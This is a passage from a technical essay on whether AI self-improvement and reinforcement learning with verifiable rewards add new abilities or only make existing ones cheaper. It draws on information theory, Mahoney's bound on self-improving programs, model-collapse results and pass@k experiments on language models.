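Philosophers have faced the same problem in logic. People learn from proofs, but on the usual account the conclusion of a valid deduction conveys nothing new, because it is true in every situation where the premises are true. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called the failure to explain this the "scandal of deduction".

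Whether solving a sudoku puzzle produces new information depends on how information is measured. The printed clues allow only one solution, so in one sense they already contain all the information, but many other grids still look possible to someone who has just started. Hintikka's *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* distinguishes surface information, measured by counting the grids that only look possible, from depth information, which is measured without them. Solving the puzzle adds surface information and leaves depth information unchanged.

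Hintikka's account covers only part of logic. It locates the gain in certain inferences that bring new individuals into the argument, as when a geometer says "take a point on this line". D'Agostino and Larese (2023) identify conceptual and technical difficulties in this account. Floridi and D'Agostino (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, note that the puzzle is just as serious in Boolean logic, which deals only with statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". Even there, probably no method can always decide quickly whether a conclusion follows. They propose a series of logics, each of which a computer can handle in reasonable time. The early ones allow few temporary assumptions, such as a sudoku player's "suppose this cell is a 4", while later ones allow deeper chains of them and take longer to compute. On this account, how much a deduction tells someone depends on how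 much work that person could have done unaided.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a quantity. They start with a set V of prediction methods that a reasoner can afford to use. The reasoner wants to predict Y, and may first look at X. The remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any method f in V achieves

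where f[x](y) is the probability that the method gives to the true outcome y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reasoner cannot look at X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Processing can increase usable information when V is limited, but not when V contains every possible method, because usable information is then ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message encrypted with a public key that everyone knows. Suppose the message reveals whether an attack will come at dawn or at dusk, and both are equally likely beforehand. It carries one bit of mutual information about the attack, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. If V contains only methods for reading ordinary language, the best available prediction is still fifty-fifty, so the usable information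 is zero. Decryption raises it to one bit, which a general could act on, without adding anything from outside the message.

The decryption has to lie outside V, because a reasoner that could already decrypt the message would have found the encrypted version just as useful. Distillation fits this definition well when V is the set of functions that a network can compute in a single run. The slow search lies outside V but produces solved problems that a function inside V can learn from.

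### Structure and randomness

Usable information depends on choosing something to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, want a measure of how much a limited learner can take away from a dataset whatever it later does with it. They consider all the programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

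The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of additional bits needed to write down the data given the program. For the best program P*, the length |P*| is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure the learner can find in the time allowed, and the entropy measures what still looks random.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the present states of that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, because there was little to learn, and they made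 no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. In all three cases the first row and the rule determine the last row, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from seeing it.

Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but it can also create noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a few random bits into many, looks almost completely random to any fast learner and has almost no epiplexity. The order of the data can also matter. Models trained on the same chess games learned more structure when each record gave the final position before the moves, apparently because they had to infer how the position came about.

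Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, they prove that data with ever more epiplexity exist, but the proven growth is only logarithmic in the size of the data. The evidence that computation can produce large amounts of structure comes instead from trained systems. For example, AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, started from simple rules and ended with megabytes of information in its weights.

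### Mahoney's bound on self-improving programs

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney measured programs instead of data and reached a result that seems much more pessimistic. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Mahoney's proof concerns a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, …, each of which writes the next. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney defines a goal as a function that assigns a value to every possible output, and one program improves on another, roughly, if it reaches higher values in the same running time. P₁ is recursively self-improving if each later program in the sequence improves on the one before it.

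Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The reason is simple. To describe P_n, it is enough to give P₁ and the number n, along with the instruction to keep running each program until it has written the next. Ignoring small terms,

K(P_n) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a constant

After a million generations, the gain is about 20 bits, or two to three characters of text.

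The gain need not be zero. In a mailing-list post quoted by McCabe (2008), Peter de Blanc describes a machine that builds an exact copy of itself except for a model number, which goes up by one each time. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so an endless series of different machines must eventually include more complex ones. The model number alone can account for all the growth that Mahoney's bound allows, without making the machines better at anything.

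Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to ability because it measures the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. AlphaGo Zero's second training run consisted of 29 million games. If its random choices came from a generator with a known seed, someone with the original code could rebuild the final network from the number of games alone, which takes about 25 bits to specify. Rebuilding it would take 40 days on the same hardware, whereas a saved copy of the network could be used immediately.

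The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point with a simulated evolution of 10^44 organisms. The winner is no more complex than the code for the contest, because the code determines who wins. A few million random changes to the winner's genes would greatly increase its complexity but probably kill it. The essay accepts that a closed system has mathematical limits, such as being unable to decide for all programs much longer than itself whether they ever stop. But it argues that these limits are extremely remote, and that looking at the stars would not help much, since a closed system with enough memory could generate every possible view of the sky.

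Mahoney's bound does constrain how much a program can learn about the world through self-modification alone. Suppose a successor's memory contains the results of a thousand independent experiments, each with two equally likely outcomes. Describing that memory takes about a thousand bits that the first program did not have, and a million generations of pure self-modification could supply only 20. In a 2008 message quoted by Denis (2008), Mahoney wrote that recursive self-improvement should use no outside information that was unavailable at the start, which excludes experiments. He did not count machine learning or human education as examples either. The bound therefore does not limit what a laboratory can learn by continuing to take measurements.

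### Generating and verifying

A closed system can still benefit from checking its own answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues measure the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's accuracy rises when it filters its answers using its own judgement. Suppose the model accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Filtering then changes the odds that an answer is correct as follows:

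odds after = odds before × a / b

If half of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 75%. If the model accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering doesn't improve accuracy, however many answers it generates.

The gap can be negative. Song and colleagues tested the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and measured the gap relative to how much room each model had to improve. When the models judged an answer by choosing between "correct" and "incorrect", the relative gap rose from −1.6% for a model with half a billion weights to 7.5% at seven billion, fell to −6.1% at 14 billion, and rose again to 4.6% at 72 billion. When the models reasoned before deciding, the gap was below 4% for every model and positive for all but the smallest.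 Current models may well be much better judges than these old ones, but the results show that a larger model is not automatically better at checking itself.

Repeating the process does not multiply the gain. Suppose training on accepted answers works so well that the model now produces only answers of that kind. A verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer will accept all of them, including the 25% that are wrong, so a second round on the same problems changes nothing. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a more general result for linear regression, that filtering helps at first by removing noise, but after many rounds the model converges on the verifier's assumptions, including any bias in them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that self-improvement in present systems levels off and that models' judgments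 of their own work are fragile, although the experiments it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024.

A judge that learns along with the model may get worse rather than level off. Li and colleagues trained a model to decide whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer of the same responses each time, until it rejected nearly all of them, although each set of criticisms looked reasonable by itself.

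Li and colleagues conclude that the judge must stay fixed. They cite a system from Anthropic in which a separate, unchanging judge produced large gains over having one model do the work and assess it. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the judge fixed, since separating the two jobs may help by itself. Keeping the judge fixed also doesn't guarantee new information. A frozen copy of the starting model may stop later models from drifting, but it has no information about the world that the starting model lacked.

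Proof checkers are a harder case for the theory of Li and colleagues, who count them among the outside signals that make improvement possible. A proof checker is itself a program, and anyone with its code and enough time can work out all of its outputs. If the model's data already include that code, I(X; S | D) is zero, and the formula implies that the checker cannot help. Yet models trained with proof checkers have improved greatly, because they gain usable information, which the formula does not count.

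### Training with no verifier and no fresh data

Without a verifier or new data, sampling errors build up. Suppose the model of the bent coin generates 100 tosses, a new model learns only from those, and so on. If the first batch contains 57 heads, the next model takes 0.57 as the chance of heads, and nothing corrects the estimate towards the real coin's value. If p is the estimated chance, then p(1 − p), which is zero for a coin that always lands the same way, shrinks on average by 1% per round. After 500 rounds, the model almost certainly gives heads a probability of 0 or 1. Rare events are especially likely to be lost. An event with a probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once it is absent, no later model will produce it.

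This is a simple form of model collapse. Li and colleagues cite work by Shumailov, Alemohammad and others in which generative models lose rare patterns and reinforce their own errors. The main reply, which they attribute to Gerstgrasser and co-workers, is that collapse is strongest when synthetic data gradually replaces real data, and milder when developers keep mixing in some real data.

The share of real data can even shrink towards zero. In a simplified model that Zenil and colleagues use, which ignores sampling error, a share α_s of the training data in round s comes from the real source and the rest from the previous model. The fraction of the original error that survives after t rounds is

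(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_t)

If the real shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this product is 1/(t + 1), so the error shrinks toward zero. If they fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never drops below one half, so at least half of the original error always remains. Zenil and colleagues conclude that how a developer updates the model matters more than the proportion of synthetic data. They still hold that a system can't improve by copying its own output, because it needs some criterion for what counts as better.

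Verification can supply that criterion, but a strict verifier leaves fewer examples to learn from. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this trade-off for a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, without revealing the right ones.

### Five cases

An improvement is a discovery gain if it depends on an answer that the system's data, code and rules don't settle, meaning that two possible worlds could agree on all of those and still differ on the answer. The system then needs outside information. If the answer is already settled, and the old system could have found it within its developer's realistic budget, finding it with less computation is an amortization gain. If the old system could not have found it within that budget, the improvement came from derivation, which means working out, by computation alone, what follows from what the system already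 has.

A distilled small model is the clearest case of amortization. The first imaginary laboratory could already solve its programming problems, and distillation only reduced the compute needed to solve them. The test suite added no outside information, since each result follows from the program and the tests. If the laboratory had distilled a competitor's model instead, the improvement would be a discovery gain for the laboratory, because the competitor's weights reflect data and experiments that the laboratory never had. For the industry as a whole it would still be amortization, because someone could already do the work with more compute. A forecast therefore has to specify whether its "system" is one company or the whole field.

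A Go program that receives only the rules improves by derivation. Its strategies are derived rather than discovered, even though they surprised human experts, because the rules determine the best moves. The rules are outside information, but the developer supplied them once, at the beginning, and the result of every later game follows from them and the moves. Amortization describes each round of AlphaGo Zero's training well, since the network learned to imitate a search that the program had just run. It does not describe the whole run, because the original random network would have needed an impractically deep search to play at the final level.

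The same reasoning applies to a theorem proved from axioms. One example from 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is about maps that use polynomials to move the points of a space. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

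By Mahoney's measure, such a result can contain almost no information. A short program could list all polynomial maps with whole-number coefficients in order of length, test each one, and stop at the first counterexample. The counterexample's complexity is at most the length of that program. But searching the list this way would take far too long, and mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. Saying that the model already contained the answer implicitly would erase the difference between a solved problem and an open one.

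Later in the year, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem in the same way. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the trivial one containing only zero, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the five-page paper, which constructs an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. This required no measurements of the world. The model relied on a great deal of human mathematics, but that was already in its training data. Training the next model on the proof will now take little compute, and that step will be amortization.

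Timing a kernel on real hardware produces a discovery gain. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on an AI chip. Li and colleagues mention systems that generate many kernels, check that the outputs are correct and keep the fastest. Correctness can be derived from the code, but speed also depends on details of the chip, such as how long its memory takes to respond, which the developer usually does not know in full. With a complete description of the chip, a patient engineer could calculate the speed instead of measuring it, and the gain would then count as derivation. In practice, measuring is easier and takes a fraction of a second. A discovery gain can therefore be quick, and it can also involve very little information in Shannon's sense, since ten bits are enough to identify the fastest of 1,024 kernels.

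The result of a large training run is the hardest to classify. On a strict reading it is derivation, because the laboratory already has the code, data and chips that determine the outcome, apart from small rounding differences. But that reading would make almost all AI research derivation, including the several hundred experiments at the second imaginary laboratory. It is more useful to call the result a discovery, because researchers cannot calculate it in full for less than the run costs, so they have to do the run and observe what happens, as a chemist would with a reaction. If the laboratory then tests the model on new users or freshly collected data, the result is a discovery on the strict reading too.

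Self-play games and training experiments are both computations whose results nobody knows in advance, but extra thought can replace self-play more easily than it can replace experiments. A Go program can search longer and play better without playing another game, whereas a million AI researchers thinking about a new training method may still not know whether it works on a large model. This difference is a matter of degree and depends on how good the researchers' theories are. Training runs seem to resemble the cellular automaton rule 54, which is partly predictable. For example, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from much smaller models. With better theory, researchers could derive more of these results instead of having to discover them, and a forecaster who prefers the strict reading would have to track derivations that require large experiments separately.

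### What limits each source of gain

Amortization is limited by the size of the amortization gap and by how much of it the network can learn to close. Adding researchers does not widen the gap. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes no further speedup is possible.

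Derivation is limited by computation and by the supply of reliable verifiers. The consequences of mathematical axioms have no known end, although new ones may become much harder to find. More chips or more efficient models directly allow more search, so the growth equation, in which research labour is computing power multiplied by software, fits derivation best. It fits only where results are easy to check, because a model that generates a million essays about history still needs some way to tell which ones are right.

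Discovery requires access to whatever the researchers want to measure. Testing a kernel takes a moment on the right chip, while a large training run takes experiment compute and months of waiting. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,024 equally plausible training methods works. Testing them one at a time would take about 512 experiments on average. If a researcher can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining methods, ten are enough. No researcher can reliably find the working method with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments, because each one provides at most one bit of information.

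## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones cheaper?

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The gains count as amortization if the model before this training could have found the same answers in a practical number of attempts, and as derivation otherwise.

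Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by arguing that models trained with reinforcement learning stay within the abilities of their base models. Later experiments suggest that this is mostly right when pretraining covered the training problems well, and wrong when the problems are slightly too hard for the base model.

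### How the training works

Training usually starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text in its main training run, known as pretraining. The developer also needs problems with known answers, or programming tasks with test suites. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, and writes out its reasoning each time. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, then scores each attempt i against the rest of its group:

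advantage of i = (reward of i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and those in the wrong ones a little less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats, typically for a few hundred steps.

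The developer never shows the model a worked solution. If all eight attempts fail, no attempt scores above the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen things the model already does occasionally. But an improved model makes attempts that the old one almost never made, as in AlphaGo Zero's repeated rounds, so we can't infer from this how far the process can go.

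### One attempt or 256

Most of the evidence compares pass@k before and after training. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. The final figure is the average over all problems.

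*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the newest measurements. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with four and eight billion weights, and tested them on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within k attempts.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
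|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

Training nearly doubles the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model does as well when given four attempts. By 256 attempts each, the trained model no longer has an advantage. Comparing the models by number of attempts also favors the trained model, because its answers are about twice as long. With the tokens the trained model uses for 64 attempts, the base model can make 128 and solve 52.5% of the problems, against 51.9% for the trained model.

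Two problems from AIME 2024 show how reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy but lower its pass@k at large k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, reports that a small base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Average accuracy on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, while pass@128 fell from 100% to 50%.

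### The case for amortization

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They mostly tested publicly available models with 7 to 32 billion weights that several groups had trained with different methods. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a trained 32-billion-weight model solved more problems than its base model when each had one attempt per problem, but about 9% fewer when each had 128. On AIME 2024, the base version of a smaller model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved.

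They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Over 450 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. With longer training, pass@256 fell further. Five other algorithms, run for a shorter time, gave results similar to GRPO's. In every case the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so even on this sceptical reading, much amortization was left to do.

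Yue and colleagues found a different effect in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The distilled model beat the base model at every k. As when a lab distills a competitor's model, this is a discovery gain for the small model but amortization for the field.

If training only brings out what the base model contains, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a form of the sharpening described earlier and no verifier. They sample responses in proportion to p⁴, where p is the base model's probability for a complete response. This strongly favours the likelier responses. Exact sampling is infeasible, so their program writes 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It makes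 ten such attempts at revision before writing the next 192 tokens.

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from a standard mathematics collection, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new sampler and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the model had not trained on, it scored 57.3% with the sampler and 53.7% after reinforcement learning. The sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

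These results are only partial evidence of an amortization gain. Extra computation at the time of use nearly replaces the training, but much of the improvement comes from making the model favour likelier next tokens. Karan and Du's model scored 69.0% with that change alone. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a milder version of that setting as their baseline, and the sampler then recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the same 500 problems. On AIME, the sampler gave no consistent gain, and responses more often got stuck in repetition or ended without an answer.

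Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the base version of Qwen3-4B write solutions, but substituted the trained version's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90% of the gain in accuracy from training. Making only the first word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the way trained models stop to check their work, cut accuracy by more than half.

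The base model can therefore write almost all of a good solution, which supports the amortization view. But its probabilities don't reliably identify the few choices that matter, which training found with the help of a verifier. The two models combined also solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model and probably more than the base model. The trained model's choices are apparently useful even on problems it can't solve by itself, although running both models at every step takes a lot of compute.

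### ProRL and the test of longer training

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, is a well-known argument that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if training runs long enough and covers varied kinds of problems. If that is right, a few hundred training steps on competition mathematics would be a poor test of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

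Yang tested the ProRL model again, along with others, and found faults in the evidence on both sides. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so the curves for a base model and its trained version can appear to cross by chance. Of nine public models tested under common settings, including four that Yue and colleagues relied on, only one narrowly passed a proper statistical test for a crossing, and that result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The limit on response length can also change the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its attempts and its trained version in 12%, and each unfinished attempt counted as a failure. The same pair showed no crossing at that limit and a clear one at 32,000 tokens.

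On 1,060 fresh competition problems with the longer limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model was 11 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and 2 points behind at k = 128. Another model of that size had similar results. Two trained models with seven billion parameters showed no significant loss, and one of them stayed ahead of its base model at every k, so the loss occurs in some models but not all.

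The loss is also concentrated in a few problems. The ProRL model never solved 33 of the problems that its base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and by the same count it solved about 11 that the base model had not. On the 33, it usually finished its reasoning normally and gave an answer, often the same wrong one. Of the hardest problems, which the base model had solved exactly once, the ProRL model never solved 44%, while the typical success rate on the others rose sevenfold. So reinforcement learning greatly raises the success rate on most hard problems and lowers it on a few, and an average over all of them hides both effects.

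Yang then compared methods on a single base model with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four versions trained by GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they were 10 to 17 problems behind out of 3,000. These final gaps could be due to chance, though the crossing was statistically clear for one of the four. A fifth version, trained to imitate written solutions to 1,405 problems, stayed ahead of the base model and finished 24 problems ahead, but its accuracy on a single attempt rose only about half as much as with GRPO. Training on verdicts about whether answers are correct seems better for making a model reliable, while training on worked solutions, which contain outside information, seems better for widening the range of problems it can solve.

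### Combining skills

A new ability might be a new combination of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, a model that knows that f reverses a string and g doubles every letter can turn "abc" into "cba" or "aabbcc", but it may still fail to work out that f(g("abc")) is "ccbbaa". Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine functions they know, and that this is a new skill.

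Researchers disagree about whether a model must have seen some combinations before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems made of chains of small calculations. Models whose earlier training included worked examples with two calculations learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five. Models without such examples did not improve at all, although they could do each calculation separately.

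*Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) suggests why. On chains of five string operations, the model never produced a correct answer during reinforcement learning, even with twice the usual number of attempts, so it received no reward. It improved steadily after a short warm-up on composed examples, which the researchers had built by running the model one operation at a time and feeding each output into the next operation. The warm-up mattered less in a Python task where the model occasionally succeeded without it. There, the model reached 55.6% with the warm-up and half the training budget, compared with 54.3% with the full budget and no warm-up. Reinforcement learning can apparently teach a model to combine skills, provided that something produces the first few successes. In the string task, a simple search produced them using only operations the model could already perform.

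The choice of training problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills often improves them but does not reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them, whereas training on the combined tasks improves both. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed problems that needed both, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that called for an unfamiliar strategy.

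### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning separately

Only the developer of an ordinary language model knows what its pretraining text contained, so a skill that seems new after reinforcement learning may be one the model already had but rarely showed. A few studies avoid this problem by pretraining small models from scratch.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on ten billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems, which were set in stories about zoos or schools and took two to ten operations to solve. It then trained the model further with GRPO on problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

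On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model solved occasionally, improved pass@128 both at those lengths and on problems with 15 to 20, which it almost never solved. The largest improvement was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not reliably have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that each side is right about the problems it studied, since standard mathematics and programming tasks are well covered in pretraining and the synthetic skill tests are not.

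The paper also varied the share of pretraining data that used a second kind of story. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to reason in that setting. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve problems with 20 operations, even though the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. In this experiment, reinforcement learning needed some knowledge from pretraining to build on, but a small amount was enough.

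*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reaches a similar conclusion in an artificial language where researchers can check every step. There, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Training the model only on its successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of pretraining instead. Among its chess models, which had between five million and one billion weights, those with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and ended up better. A mathematics model with a billion weights showed the same pattern. This makes it hard to tell how much each stage contributes to the final ability, because a better base model also makes reinforcement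 learning more productive.

### What pass@k leaves out

A model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, so some of the base models' success at large k could be luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. These samples are small, but the same crossing appears in programming, where passing a whole test suite by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably explain only a small part of the pattern.

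Pass@k also doesn't measure the work of finding the correct answer among the k. A test suite makes this easy, but a user with 256 different answers to a question and no way to check them is much worse off than one whose model is usually right the first time.

A more serious objection concerns tasks on which the base model's success rate is effectively zero. The LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* includes the example of a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If the model gets each step right half of the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, and nobody will make that many. Raising the success rate of each step to 97% would make the whole task succeed more than half of the time, which is a new ability for anyone who needs the task done.

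For each individual step, however, the improvement has only reduced the number of attempts needed. With a way to check individual steps, the old model would reach 97% on each step in five attempts and could finish the whole task after about 40 attempts at single steps. Without one, it would need a million attempts at the whole task. The same improvement therefore counts as amortization if a verifier for the steps exists and as derivation if it does not. A commenter in the discussion adds that the gain has a ceiling, because once every step is close to 100% reliable, further progress requires steps that the model could not do at all.

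Reinforcement learning could not start from the whole 20-step task either, because rewards would be too rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that for such problems the developer has to supply some structure first, such as shorter versions of the task.

### How much a verdict can teach

A pass-or-fail verdict contains very little information. If attempts succeed with probability p, each verdict carries on average

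H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half. At a success rate of 1% it is

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

and at one in a million it is about 0.00002 bits, so a single bit takes almost 50,000 attempts.

Pretraining gives the model much more information per token than reinforcement learning does. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits for most of a pretraining run. The trained Qwen3-4B model wrote about 6,500 tokens per attempt on AIME. An attempt of that length with a 1% chance of success yields roughly 240,000 times less information per token than pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a model also takes longer to write a token than to process one from existing text.

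The calculation explains why developers choose problems of medium difficulty. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. *Bits per sample* argues that reinforcement learning provides nearly as much information per sample as pretraining only late in training, when the model is already fairly good.

It also limits how many facts a model can acquire from verdicts. The longest run by Yue and colleagues involved 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts per problem. The weights of such a model take up about 14 gigabytes, but the run's 460,800 verdicts carried at most 58 kilobytes of information, which is too little to teach a model the contents of an encyclopedia.

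But a few bits can be enough to select a valuable ability, just as ten bits can identify the fastest of 1,024 kernels. The rule "apply the second function to the output of the first" is short, yet it works for every pair of functions a model can already apply. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games carried less than four megabytes of information, and the program became far stronger than any human player, though it also learned from the search's choice at every move. We should therefore expect low information per attempt whether training reduces the compute needed to find old solutions or combines old skills into new ones, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. It is evidence only against the idea that pass-or-fail rewards could replace the knowledge from pretraining.

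### Frontier models

The language models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and most have fewer than ten billion. Researchers typically trained them for a few hundred steps on a fixed set of problems. A frontier developer can do two things that these experiments mostly did not. It can keep replacing problems that have become too easy, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend, so that the model always trains on problems near the limit of its ability. It can also return to pretraining to add missing skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work in which extra pretraining on examples of particular reasoning habits allowed a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning to improve again. The loss of rare solutions at large k, which is small and does not appear in every model, is therefore weak evidence that frontier models will stop improving.

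The experiments are evidence against treating all gains from reinforcement learning alike. A forecaster should expect amortization on material that pretraining covered well, with most of the saving coming early. If a developer can keep supplying slightly harder problems and checking the answers, the model can derive solutions that its predecessor had no realistic chance of finding. The supply of such problems then becomes the limit. Rewards based on measurements, such as the speed of the chip programs a model writes, can even produce discovery gains. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that agents interacting with an environment over many steps might go further.

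A developer could measure the split between amortization and discovery gains for its own models. It would save a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, give that copy a verifier and as many tokens per problem as the training used, and count the problems that only the trained model can solve.

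## How much past software progress came from each source

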